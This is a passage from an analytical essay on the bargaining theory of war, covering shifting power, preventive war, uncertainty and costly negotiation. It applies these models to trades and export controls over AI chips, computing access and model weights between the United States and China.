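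The result in the one-point case depends on who makes the offers. Neither side ever prefers fighting to keeping the current border, so a different bargaining procedure could leave the border where it is. Under offence dominance, the procedure matters much less. Fearon shows that if the border starts outside a central zone, the weaker side loses everything or nearly everything under any bargaining procedure, as long as the two sides stay at peace and the border keeps moving in one direction. If each side would lose 3.3 years of benefits by going to war, the central zone in the two-point case runs from about 37% to 63%.

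He also notes that many scholars think nuclear weapons have created defence dominance between the major powers. If so, a concession to a nuclear rival would be less likely to lead to further concessions that end in elimination.

Taking territory in small steps is an old strategy. *Salami Tactics*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, traces its title phrase to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed to have cut off parts of his rivals' party like slices of salami. The article cites a finding by Dan Altman that since the First World War, states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by seizing it than by threatening a rival into giving it up.

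But *Salami Tactics* also gives reasons to doubt that real states would let themselves be eliminated this way. In Fearon's model, the rival knows that every slice will be followed by another, and accepts anyway because fighting would be no better. In the article's own model, the rival doesn't know how many more slices are coming, and it is more likely to retaliate if it fears there will be many. It can also retaliate without going to war, for example with sanctions. A state that could punish each small demand without much harm to itself would have less reason to accept it.

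### What a jump does

Giving up territory in small slices keeps the peace only if each slice has a small effect on the balance of power. Suppose two states face each other across a river, and whichever holds both banks can easily invade the other. The first metre of land on the far side is then worth far more than the metre before it. The state that wants it can't credibly promise not to exploit its new position, so its rival may prefer to fight before giving up anything. Fearon gives the Golan Heights as a real example of strategic territory.

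A jump leads to war only if one side would rather fight than accept the current border. Otherwise nobody has to hand over the riverbank. The border can stay where it is if the two states divide the territory roughly in line with their strength, and an overwhelmingly strong state already holds nearly everything. The danger of war is greatest when the balance of power is moderately uneven. Fearon sees this as a better argument for the old belief that imbalances of power cause wars, because it explains why the weaker side doesn't just make concessions.

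Territory that comes only in large pieces causes the same problem. In the one-point case above, the rival accepts losses of about half a point a year. If the smallest piece it could give up were a whole point, it would refuse.

In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can cause war if the states are patient enough, partly because he treats war as a one-off loss, which matters little to very patient states. Powell reworked the model so that war destroys a fraction d of all benefits, and found that whether Fearon's result holds then depends on which side makes the offers.

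Suppose the rising state holds 20% of the territory but has a one-in-three chance of winning a war. With d = 0.2, fighting is worth 0.27 a year to it, so it will attack unless it gets more land. But the next piece of land makes its chance of winning jump.

- If the declining state makes the offers, it keeps the later surplus and will hand over the land unless the jump is more than about 26 points. For very patient states, the limit is d/(1 − d), or 25 points.
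- If the rising state makes the offers, its rival will fight over a jump of about 1.4 points. Between very patient states, any jump is enough.

Powell thinks jumps of 25 points are much less plausible than small ones, and that rivers and mountain ranges are therefore less dangerous than Fearon's model implies. This is reassuring only if the declining state can expect to keep most of the surplus after the jump.

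### Why not trade away some of the power?

If a coming gain in power would cause a war, the rising state could give up part of the gain. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why it wouldn't. In the running example, a state that would cause a war by jumping from 33% to 90% does much better by limiting its rise to two points.

Chadefaux separates benefits, which states enjoy, from capabilities, which affect only who would win a war. In the model, two states bargain over both for two years. Each offer specifies how to divide the territory this year and the capabilities that determine each side's odds of winning a war next year. If capabilities are freely divisible and transferable, war never happens, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been. This is because one side can always offer to keep the balance of capabilities as it is and divide the territory to match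 it. Both sides prefer this to fighting because it avoids the losses of war.

The rising state still makes a promise about the future, but it keeps that promise by acting now, for example by scrapping battleships it could have used to threaten others next year. This makes the trade more credible than a promise to demand less once it is strong, but only for as long as it would take to build new ships.

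In the standard model, a shift in power causes war because nobody can stop it. Chadefaux's model lets the two sides stop it by agreement, which makes his result less surprising. His main contribution is to show that if a shift in power led to war, something must have prevented the rivals from bargaining over the shift itself, and that obstacle is what needs explaining.

States do make such bargains. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their navies, and the deal included destroying 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones. It lasted until Japan withdrew in the 1930s. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, instead let German industry grow but put coal and steel production, which any war would have required, under the supervision of a shared authority.

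Territorial compensation, which Fearon had linked to this problem, worked similarly. When Russia overran Moldavia and Wallachia in 1769, Austria's leaders feared that Russia was becoming too strong and considered war. Instead, Austria, Prussia and Russia each took part of Poland in 1772, which restored the balance between them.

Chadefaux thinks such bargains are more common than these cases suggest, because states often avoid growth that would alarm their rivals without any treaty to record it. This is plausible but hard to test, since almost any peaceful period would fit. Such restraint also doesn't always prevent war. In one of his examples, France ordered its troops on 30 July 1914 to stay ten kilometres back from the German border, but the two countries were at war within days.

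### When such trades fail

Some sources of power, such as morale or technical knowledge, are hard to hand over. Chadefaux replies that they matter mainly in combination with material ones. If power depends on M^a × I^(1−a), where M is material strength and I is everything immaterial, a state can still reach any level of power by changing M alone. This is true at any one moment, but the M required changes as I changes. If a = 1/2 and growing know-how doubles I, the state has to halve M to keep its power constant, so a treaty that froze the number of weapons would not stop the balance of power from shifting.

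Other capabilities can't be divided finely enough for a compromise. A country can't give up half of its first nuclear weapon, for example. If it keeps the weapon, its rival may attack, but if it gives the weapon up, it may itself become the side that fears a later shift in power.

Trades can also fail when, as in Fearon's model, the same object provides both benefits and power. Chadefaux shows that Fearon's guarantee of peace depends on both sides being equally patient. Suppose a challenger holds 55% of the territory in a two-year game but would win a war 75% of the time. Each extra point of territory adds five points to that chance, and each side loses 5% of a year's benefits by fighting. If both sides value the second year as much as the first, they can agree to give the challenger between 57% and 58% in the first year. If the challenger cares only about the first year, it will fight unless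 it gets at least 70%. Its rival still won't offer more than 58%, because more land would make the challenger almost certain to win a war the following year. If the two could trade land and weapons separately, the challenger could take more land now and give up weapons in return.

A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour also becomes weaker against all the others, and Chadefaux finds that this can make war the better option. Voters and soldiers may also object to a deal. In 1930, an assassin tried to kill the Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, whose agreement to new naval limits had angered nationalists and the army. Leaders also can't guarantee that the next government will honour the deal.

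### Chips, computing access and model weights

States might bargain over three things in AI that are both benefits and sources of power: chips, computing access, and model weights. Computing access is the use of someone else's chips over a network. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

In November 2026, the United States tightened its control over the second. Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy the most advanced US chips, but some were renting them in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau argues that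 this computing power could help train AI models for developing weapons, spying and disrupting computer networks.

The rule is also meant to separate benefits from power, as in Chadefaux's model. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because the bureau doesn't consider them the same kind of threat. But unlike a battleship, which has few peaceful uses, a chip used to recommend videos could be training a model later the same day. The exemption therefore depends on knowing how customers use the chips.

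| | Chips | Computing access | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a state hand over just a part? | Yes, chip by chip | Yes, even by the hour | Not usefully, but it could share a weaker model |
| How does it change hands? | By shipping | Over a network | By copying, so the giver keeps it too |
| Can the rivals measure it? | Mostly, apart from smuggling | The amount is easier to measure than the use | The size is easy to measure, but the military value isn't |
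| Can the giver take it back? | Rarely, though chips become outdated | Yes, but not the models already trained with it | No |

Computing access comes closest to meeting these models' assumptions, because a state can offer it in very small, measurable amounts. The rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones. Operators therefore can't avoid it by splitting a large project among linked sites. The limit also covers chips that their owner later starts using for a restricted customer.

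A customer could apparently still stay under the limit at each of several unconnected data centres. It would be awkward to train one large model this way, but much less awkward to run many copies of an existing one.

Access is also the easiest of the three to withdraw. Data centres that were already supplying restricted customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or face limits on future exports. The United States can pressure operators through their need for new chips, without having to recover any old ones. Customers would keep the models they have already trained, though, so cutting off access slows a rival's growth without undoing it.

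This makes access safer to give but less reliable as compensation. Suppose a rising state offered its rival access to computing to make up for the rival's decline. The rising state could switch that access off as soon as it was strong enough, so the offer would be worth little more than a promise of future benefits. Chips inside the rival's borders would be more reliable compensation. They would also give the rival more military power, which would reduce the shift in power that caused the problem.

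The effect of restricting China's access to chips therefore depends on which side is declining. If the United States is losing its lead, the restriction slows the shift and gives the United States an alternative to preventive war that the simple models leave out. If the United States is pulling further ahead, the same restriction makes China decline faster and could give China a reason to attack. Each government may believe that it is the one falling behind.

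The rule also differs from the bargains Chadefaux describes, because China gets nothing in return. In 1922, each major naval power gave something up. The day after the bureau released the rule, China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The bureau will decide on data-centre licences case by case, so the United States could still trade access for something it wants, in amounts as small as it likes.

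Limits on chips would become less effective as know-how improved. If better methods each year halved the number of chips needed to train an equally capable model, a fixed limit would allow twice as much progress the next year. The two sides would have to keep lowering the limit just to hold the balance of power steady.

Model weights are the riskiest of the three to trade. A state that shared its best model with its rival could close much of a gap in power and still keep the model, which isn't possible with territory. But the rival would gain the model's full military value at once and could keep it permanently. That jump in power would be large enough to matter only if the best model were far enough ahead of the next one. The United States created an export-control category for some model weights in January 2025, as part of a wider rule that it never enforced. Morrison Foerster reports that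 the November rule abolished that category.

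## What if neither side is sure how strong the other is or will become?

So far, both sides have known who would win a war today, how fast that will change and how much a war would destroy. Real governments have to guess, and the consequences depend on what they don't know:

- Some information is private to one side, such as how well its missiles work or how many losses its public would accept.
- Under shared uncertainty, neither side knows. In 1910, nobody could say how much aircraft would matter in the next war.
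- A state may also be unsure whether its rival is secretly building up strength. The rival knows the answer, but it is also choosing what to do, and its choice depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught.

Shared uncertainty is the easiest kind to add to the model. The value of war to each state changes in proportion to its chance of winning, so two states that know only the odds of a shift behave as if its average size were certain. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rising state's chance of winning will jump from 33% to 90% next year, and otherwise it will stay the same. The average rise is 2.8 percentage points. If the rising state makes the offers, this is above the limit of 2.4 points, so the declining state attacks, even though the jump will probably never happen. If the declining state instead expects to keep the later surplus, it attacks only when the chance of the jump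 is above about 48%.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, states have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and they keep updating their estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than in models where states know how power will shift. Tests on past power shifts and interstate wars support this. The finding is compatible with the 5% example, which assumes that a state fears a huge jump. States that extrapolate from the past might rarely fear one, except from a technology too new to have a track record.

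### When every offer is a gamble

When a rival has private information about its strength, a state deciding what to offer faces what Powell calls a risk–return trade-off. If it offers less, it keeps more if the rival accepts, but the rival is more likely to refuse and fight. The best offer usually carries some risk of war.

A small shift in power can create this gamble. In the game Powell uses to introduce the problem, the old terms stay in place after an offer is refused, unless one side would rather fight. Suppose the old terms give the rising state 0.27 a year, slightly more than the 0.267 it could get by fighting. Its rival can then safely refuse any demand for more.

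Next year, the rising state's chance of winning will go up by one percentage point. This is well below the 2.4-point limit, so its rival has no reason to attack before then. But fighting will then be worth 0.275 to the rising state, more than its old share, so it can credibly threaten war. It makes one final demand without knowing how much its rival would lose in a war. It thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the rival would lose two-fifths of whatever it won, and a one-in-four chance that the rival would lose only a fifth.

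| Rising state's demand | Rival with large losses (3 in 4) | Rival with small losses (1 in 4) | Average for the rising state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | Accepts | Accepts | 0.47 |
| 0.60 | Accepts | Refuses, and the rising state gets 0.27 from war | 0.52 |

The rising state does better on average by demanding 0.60, which carries a one-in-four chance of war. If it knew its rival's losses, it would demand 0.60 from one kind of rival and 0.47 from the other, and both would accept.

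The shift matters here because it makes the rising state's threat of war believable. A one-point shift can do that only if the old terms gave the rising state little more than the least it would accept instead of fighting. If it had 0.35 a year, its chance of winning would have to reach about 44% before it could credibly threaten war. Terms that give a rising state more than its minimum therefore protect against this kind of war for a while.

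Fearon shows that a rising state can't learn how much a war would hurt its rival just by asking, because a rival facing large losses would give the same answer as one facing small losses. The answer is convincing only if the rival backs it with something a less determined state might be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or building weapons. Some of these signals work because they create a real risk of war. When power is shifting, building weapons to show resolve may also look like an attempt to speed up the shift.

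A state can also have private information about its strength, and relying on it may make both sides too optimistic about winning. In the running example, no deal can satisfy both if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%. If the declining state correctly puts its chance at 67%, a deal is ruled out only if the rising state puts its own chance above 58%, when it is really 33%.

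Two fully rational states couldn't go on disagreeing like this if they pooled what they knew. Fearon argues that they don't because each has reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength. A state that reveals a secret advantage may lose it, because its rival can prepare. He also notes that analysts with identical information might disagree because war is so complicated, but he doesn't count this as a fully rational explanation.

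### Arming in secret

In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue that the standard model leaves out a state's decision to arm. In their theory, set out more fully in *Known Unknowns*, a state pays for new weapons before it gets them, so its rival has time to attack first.

If the rival can see the investment, war never happens, however large the shift in power would be. If the new weapons would shift power too little to justify a war, the state builds them and its rival accepts them. If they would shift power more than that, the rival can credibly threaten to attack before they are ready, so the state has no reason to pay for weapons it won't get to use.

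Suppose the rising state makes the offers and could raise its chance of winning from 33% to 90% by building a new weapon. Without the weapon, it gets 0.47 a year. If it builds the weapon openly, its rival attacks, and the rising state gets only 0.27 a year. If it finishes the weapon in secret, it gets 0.92 a year. If the weapon cost nothing to build, the rival would have to detect the attempt and attack about 70% of the time for the rising state to do worse, on average, by trying.

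Suppose the rival can't see clearly whether the rising state is arming. If it never attacks on suspicion alone, the rising state has a good reason to arm in secret. But a rival that does attack on suspicion will sometimes attack a state that wasn't arming. The rising state would gain from a believable promise not to arm, but it has no way to make one.

How much suspicion it takes to start a war depends on how much the war would destroy. The sums are the same as for the 5% chance of a jump. If the rising state makes the offers, its rival attacks once it thinks the chance of a secret weapon is above these levels:

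| Share of benefits that war destroys | Suspicion that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% |

These low figures depend on the rising state taking the whole later surplus. But the pattern fits Debs and Monteiro's conclusion that war becomes more likely when information is worse, when the hidden shift in power would be larger, or when the attacker would lose less by fighting.

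Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, draws a stronger conclusion from their theory, that shifts large and fast enough to be dangerous almost always result from a decision to arm. In the 1980s, the Japanese and German economies grew quickly compared with the American economy, but neither country built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and Washington never saw their growth as a security threat. In Kocher's view, the ordinary commitment problem therefore doesn't explain preventive war, because a rival would see a dangerous build-up and deter it. He finds this reassuring about China, because it already has nuclear weapons, and a navy able to operate around the world would take decades to build in plain sight.

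Krainin's result on long shifts answers this argument, because it doesn't depend on anything being hidden. The threat of attack can deter a weapons programme because a government can decide not to start one. Economic growth is much harder to deter, and few governments would agree to stay poor to reassure a rival. So preventive war doesn't require secrecy, though secrecy may well be the more common cause when the shift comes from a single weapon.

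### Was Iraq such a war?

Debs and Monteiro use their theory to explain why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. They argue that the main aim was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, which would have protected Saddam Hussein from any later attempt to remove him. American leaders expected to defeat a non-nuclear Iraq with fairly small losses, as they had in 1991. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made them less confident that their intelligence agencies would notice a threat in time, and more worried about the consequences of missing one. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that the United States should treat some very unlikely dangers as if they were certain.

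Iraq let United Nations inspectors back in after almost four years, but their findings were ambiguous. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had disarmed, but it is hard to prove that a secret programme doesn't exist. After the invasion, it became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programme to build them. This fits the theory, in which a state can be attacked even when it isn't arming.

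The theory also suggests why the United States didn't attack North Korea, which really did have a nuclear weapons programme. North Korea could already do enormous damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, so war would have been much more destructive and nuclear weapons would have added less to North Korea's protection.

The political scientist David Lake agreed with much of this but questioned whether American leaders had been uncertain. He thought everyone in the administration was convinced Iraq was developing such weapons. If so, they acted on a false belief, and the theory doesn't explain where that belief came from. Debs and Monteiro replied that officials weren't certain Iraq was arming but couldn't rule it out or be sure of detecting a future attempt.

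Debs and Monteiro's reply shows that war didn't require certainty. They accept that the administration demanded an exceptionally high standard of proof that Iraq had disarmed, but their reply doesn't explain why. They consider the administration's aversion to risk extreme, but point out that many other American politicians also supported the war.

Lake also argued that the war looked cheap partly because the administration hadn't seriously considered what it would cost to govern Iraq afterwards, and so left out much of the total cost. An article in Washington Monthly makes a related objection, that occupying and democratising Iraq was part of the plan from the beginning and the theory doesn't clearly explain this.

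Lake also asked why Saddam didn't prove that he had no weapons of mass destruction, since he was facing almost certain war. Lake thought Saddam wanted to keep Iran and Iraq's own Shia majority guessing. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, suggests another reason. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would also have given it enough access to undermine Saddam's regime, for example by showing his enemies at home that he had none of these weapons. Washington couldn't credibly promise not to use that access. If this is right, Saddam faced a commitment problem of his own, which kept him from clearing up the uncertainty.

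### Can repeated offers reveal the truth?

In the earlier example of a gamble, the rising state made a single final demand. If it could lower its demand a week after a refusal, it would usually want to, since 0.47 is better than war. A rival with large losses would know this and refuse the first demand too. The rising state would soon have to settle for a demand that even the toughest rival would accept.

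Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, study a government that makes offers to a rebel group during a war, though the two sides could also be states. They find that when only the costs of fighting are private, the war gets shorter as the time between offers shrinks. Frequent offers can therefore stop uncertainty about costs from causing much fighting, though they don't make a shift in power smaller.

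If only the rebels know how strong they are, however, the war can last for years even if the government can make a new offer at any moment. Fearon and Jin compare this to buying a used car from someone who knows more about it than you do. The government would be willing to make concessions to a strong group to end the war. But if a weak group accepts the same offer, the government discovers that it conceded too much and would have done better to keep fighting. This gives it less reason to improve its offers quickly.

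Accepting an offer is also risky if the other side can change the terms later. In Fearon's 2007 model, a strong rebel group can't lose, while a weak one may be defeated in any period of fighting. A weak group that accepts a poor offer reveals that it is weak, and the government then cuts the offer to the minimum. Suppose either group gets 0.3 a year while it fights, and a weak one has an 80% chance of surviving each year. At δ = 0.96, a weak group that has revealed itself gets only about 0.05 a year. By pretending to be strong, it has a good chance of getting 0.3 a year instead.

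To make a weak group reveal itself, the government would have to pay it about 4.8 years' worth of all the benefits at once. But a strong group would also accept any payment above 0.3, keep the money and go back to war. Since no offer can separate the two, the government fights instead. The longer the rebels survive, the more likely they are to be strong. Eventually, the government makes an offer that either group would accept. Fearon's model explains why two sides may fight for years without making a serious offer and then reach a lasting settlement.

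A declining state could face the same problem in peacetime. It may have to accept worse terms each year because its rival really is stronger. But if it accepts too readily, it also shows that it dislikes war more than its rival thought. It could therefore refuse a concession that it would otherwise make.

But small concessions may not always invite larger demands. The economist Jean Tirole studied a relationship that continues if one side accepts the other's offer and ends for good if it refuses. He found that the proposer's best demand on the first day is still its best demand later. Asking for a little more later brings the same extra gain and risk as it would have on the first day, when the proposer decided against it.

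*Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski, 2023) shows that small, temporary shocks that the proposer can't see may overturn this result. For example, a scandal at home might make a leader less able to concede one month than the next. A slightly larger demand then causes a break only if the other side was already close to its limit and is also having a bad month. If each of these has a one-in-a-hundred chance, the risk is one in ten thousand, so the proposer asks for more. Once its rival accepts, the proposer faces the same temptation again.

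If the side receiving the demands thinks only about the present, the demands keep growing until it breaks off relations. They may grow slowly for long periods before a sudden large demand. Power doesn't shift in this model, so a peaceful relationship can break down even if neither side is getting stronger. If the receiving side looks ahead, it may stop the escalation by treating even a small extra demand as a sign of much larger ones to come. That response works less well if it can't clearly see when the proposer has demanded more than it expected.

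### When the truth makes war more likely

Better information can also start a war. Suppose the rising state makes the offers, and its chance of winning will rise next year by either one or three percentage points, with equal probability. The average is two points, so the declining state keeps the peace. If both sides learn that the true figure is three, the declining state attacks. But if the possibilities were one and five points, the average would be three, so the declining state would attack without further information. In that case, learning that the true figure was one would prevent the war.

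In Powell's example of Britain in the 1930s, the uncertainty was about Hitler's aims. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the senior British diplomat Alexander Cadogan thought the annexation might be only the first step in an expansion eastwards. By late August 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way to accommodate Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east.

Powell accepts that Germany's misjudging Britain could explain events in 1939. Britain had given way over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler had some reason to doubt that it would fight for Poland. Powell finds it much harder to explain Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940 this way, because by then Britain had been at war for months.

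Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, models Britain's problem. A declining state doesn't know whether a rising one has limited or unlimited aims. It would rather give way to a rival with limited aims but fight one with unlimited aims. It can wait and learn more, but the longer it waits, the less it gains from fighting. In the running example, if its rival is gaining five points a year, each year of delay reduces the value of fighting by a full year's benefits.

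A declining state may also learn little by waiting, since a rising state with unlimited aims has a strong incentive to seem moderate until it is stronger. Yoder argues in *Hedging for Better Bets* that a declining state can make cooperative behaviour more informative through limited containment, which means partly resisting its rival without going to war. This gives an ambitious state less reason to pretend to be moderate. It also gives the declining state a middle option between trusting its rival completely and attacking it.

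### What can rivals know about each other's AI?

AI involves all these kinds of uncertainty. Leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they have released, so a rival can't judge a laboratory's strength from its public products. Even the laboratory's own government may not know exactly what the laboratory has.

Neither side knows what an AI capability would be worth in a war. A model that is very good at finding software flaws might shut down an enemy's air defences, or it might find only flaws that the enemy has already fixed. Tests can measure how many flaws the model finds, but not how much finding them would change the chance of winning. With so little experience to go on, two governments could study the same test results and reach very different estimates of the model's military value.

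Secret arming may also be harder to deter than in Debs and Monteiro's theory, which relies on investments being visible and slow to take effect. Large data centres fit these conditions fairly well, because they take time to build and are hard to hide. But rivals would find it much harder to see what the chips are used for, and a better training method might need no new construction. Kocher's reassurance about a Chinese navy therefore doesn't apply to AI, where a rival may see that a shift in power is possible without knowing whether it has begun.

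To remove these doubts, verification would have to show how each side uses its chips as well as how many it owns, how capable its best unreleased models are, and whether its armed forces have access to those models. It would also have to show this early enough for the other side to respond before the balance of power changed.

Revealing so much could be dangerous. If a state shows its rival which software flaws its model has found, the rival can fix them. Inspectors might learn how to copy the model or where to attack the data centre. The rival may also demand more if it learns that the state is behind, or attack while it still can if it learns that the state is far ahead.

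Inspectors could instead confirm that a training run or model is below an agreed limit, without saying by how much. This would reveal less about either side's weaknesses and methods. But the two governments would first have to agree on a limit that matters for war, without knowing how much military power a model just below it would provide.

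## What if bargaining, or keeping the peace, is itself expensive?

Inspections would reveal secrets and cost money. The talks to arrange them would also cost money, and so would the armed forces that both sides would keep in the meantime. The models discussed so far leave these costs out, so in those models the two sides can divide everything that war would destroy.

### Paying to negotiate

Two sides that know everything about each other can still miss a worthwhile deal if they have to pay before each round of talks. In *Costly Bargaining and Renegotiation*, Anderlini and Felli (1999) study two sides that take turns making offers. Before each round, each side decides whether to pay its own cost of attending, which may just be its leaders' time. The round takes place only if both pay.

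By the time anyone makes an offer, that cost is gone, and the side making the offer has no reason to pay it back. If a deal would create a surplus of 1 and a round costs the two sides c₁ and c₂, they can reach a deal only if

δ(1 − c₁ − c₂) ≥ c₁ and δ(1 − c₁ − c₂) ≥ c₂

The left side is the most a state can expect when its rival makes the offer. If the state refused, it would have to wait for the next round, when both would pay again and it could get at most what was left.

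Suppose taking part in a round costs one side 0.55 and the other 0.05, with δ = 0.96. A deal would still leave a gain of 0.40 after both costs. But when its rival makes the offer, the first side can expect at most 0.38, which doesn't cover its 0.55, so it stays away from those rounds. The rival then never gets to make an offer. With nothing better to wait for, it would have to accept almost nothing when the first side makes the offer. That wouldn't cover its 0.05, so it stays away too. If each side's cost were 0.30, the total would be the same but a deal would be possible.

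Anderlini and Felli (2001), in *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem*, point out that agreeing beforehand on how to share the costs would run into the same problem, because that negotiation would have up-front costs too. Felli, Anderlini and Immordino, in *Costly Pretrial Agreements*, apply the idea to lawsuits. If the costs of settling fall mostly on the side with little bargaining power, the two sides may end up in court even though a trial wastes money.

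In the running example, peace saves five years of benefits. To rule out a deal, a round of talks would have to cost at least one side more than a year and a half of all benefits, which is more than any summit costs. Small costs can still prevent talks in two ways. Neither side will bear the cost of attending if it expects the other to stay away, so both may keep staying away. And if one side makes every offer, the other gets only its war value, so it won't attend if doing so costs it anything. The earlier calculations in which one side makes every offer therefore hold only if the other side can hear those offers at no cost.

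In Anderlini and Felli's model, the sides attend negotiations only because staying away would lead to a worse outcome, such as a long delay. The most pessimistic result is that if the sides are likely enough to be able to renegotiate and start afresh whenever such a punishment would hurt them both, the threat no longer makes them attend, and they never agree, however small the costs of attending. This seems too extreme for real diplomacy, since governments employ diplomats all the time and can send an offer without a meeting.

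### How often is it worth meeting?

The popular argument for small steps relies on the two sides meeting ever more often, but a fixed cost per meeting makes that impossible. Suppose each meeting uses up 0.1% of a year's benefits, counting both sides together, and disputes over out-of-date terms waste 1% of the benefits a year if the sides meet annually. Suppose this waste halves each time the sides double how often they meet.

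| Meetings per year | Cost of talks | Cost of out-of-date terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.33% | 0.63% |
| 12 | 1.2% | 0.08% | 1.28% |
| 365 | 36.5% | 0.003% | 36.5% |

About three meetings a year is best, and annual meetings are better than monthly ones. Daily meetings would use up more than the 20% that a war destroys. Cutting the resources each meeting uses to a quarter would only double the best number of meetings, because that number rises with the square root of the saving.

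Rivals lose little by meeting less often, since more frequent meetings barely change how large a shift in power can pass peacefully. Frequent meetings mainly let the two sides respond to surprises. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2001) models two states that renegotiate for this reason. The states don't know how an agreement will divide its gains until they have tried it. They can sign one long agreement, or a short one followed by a second negotiation that they have to pay for.

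The short agreement is worth the extra bargaining if the states dislike risk and are very unsure who will gain. It is less useful if so much else is changing that they couldn't tell what effect the agreement had. In the 1960s, for example, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were unsure how it would affect their security and their nuclear industries, so they gave it a first term of 25 years, with regular reviews, and made it permanent in 1995.

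Koremenos's later paper, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), tests the idea on a random sample of agreements on several kinds of issues. As the theory predicts, states set an end date more often when uncertainty is high and less often when a limited term is burdensome.

In the 2001 model, states renegotiate because of what they have learned, never because their bargaining power has changed, so the model doesn't show that renegotiation solves a commitment problem. A rising state has its own reason to want a short agreement. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state which expects to grow stronger gives something up by accepting terms that are hard to leave, and those are the terms that would reassure its rival.

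### Holding out for a better deal

Negotiations can also be expensive because they take a long time. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts the usual view that patience makes a deal easier to enforce, but argues that it can also make the deal harder to reach. If the terms will last for decades, a patient side has reason to hold out for better ones.

In his model, two states must choose between two possible deals, each of which favours one of them. Both lose by going without a deal, and the first to give in gets the worse one. In the equilibria with delay, neither knows exactly when the other will give in, and the average wait is

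(amount at stake per year) / (r × combined loss per year without a deal)

The amount at stake is the difference between the better and the worse deal, while the loss is the difference between the worse deal and no deal.

In Fearon's example, each side loses five times as much from a year without a deal as it could gain by winning the argument. At a discount rate of 10%, the sides take a year on average to agree, and have a 63% chance of agreeing within that time. The last column below adds a temptation to cheat. It assumes that a cheater gains 20 times the amount at stake per year until its rival notices, and that the deal then collapses permanently.

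| Discount rate | Average wait for a deal | Slowest detection that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 1.1 years |
| 10% | 1 year | 2.2 years |
| 4% | 2.5 years | 5.6 years |
| 1% | 10 years | 22 years |

Halving the discount rate doubles both figures, so more patient states can tolerate slower inspections but take longer to agree on terms. If power is shifting by ten points a year, a wait of two and a half years is enough to push any fixed division of the benefits outside the acceptable range.

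Trade talks are often contests of endurance. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the key concessions only when the US government's authority from Congress was about to expire. In talks over the following decades, the United States and the European Community let a similar deadline pass three times while each waited for the other to make concessions on farm subsidies. Fearon sees the early nuclear arms race as a contest of endurance too. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy couldn't keep up with American military production indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States its "maximum bargaining power", which it shouldn't give up for little in return.

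Fearon's result depends on the states having only two possible deals. If they can propose any compromise, models with full information usually predict immediate agreement. Fearon acknowledges this and notes that when information is private, the theory allows both quick deals and long delays, so patience may cause a standoff but doesn't have to.

The evidence from trade talks may also understate the enforcement problem. States rarely bargain seriously over a deal they expect to collapse, so the negotiations researchers can study are mostly the ones where enforcement seemed possible. Arms control has run into problems with both enforcement and bargaining. Soviet leaders rejected inspectors on their territory, and there was little serious bargaining in the 1950s. Once satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union monitor each other's missiles, the two governments spent years arguing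 over which ones to count.

If rivals make agreements that cover a shorter period, each has less reason to hold out for better terms, because less depends on them. But they then have to spend resources on more rounds of talks, and a declining state gets less protection.

### When peace costs more than war

A state that doesn't fight still has to deter an attack. Powell points out that most models include the cost of fighting but not the cost of the weapons that prevent it. A state that eliminated its rival could stop paying for those weapons, so war might be cheaper than peace even if power weren't shifting.

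In his model, two states with a combined income of 1 spend m₁ and m₂ on arms each year. If they are very patient, at least one of them prefers war when

d < m₁ + m₂ + (1 − d)g

Here g, the advantage of attacking, is the first state's chance of winning if it arms for war and attacks, minus its chance of winning if its rival does so. If g is zero and war destroys a fifth of everything, the two states would have to spend more than 20% of their income on arms. If g is ten percentage points, about 12% would be enough.

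In 1953, President Eisenhower worried about this in a letter to Dulles. He thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union only by staying permanently ready to inflict more damage than it would suffer. If that expense went on indefinitely, he wrote, it would "drive us to war" or into some kind of dictatorship. The government might then have to consider whether its duty to future generations was to start a war at the best available moment. The United States was then spending roughly 14% of its GDP on defence. Had both countries spent that share, an attacker's advantage of 7.5 points would have been enough to meet Powell's condition if war destroyed a fifth of what they had (d = 0.2). Eisenhower didn't start the war, and a nuclear war would probably have destroyed far more than a fifth.

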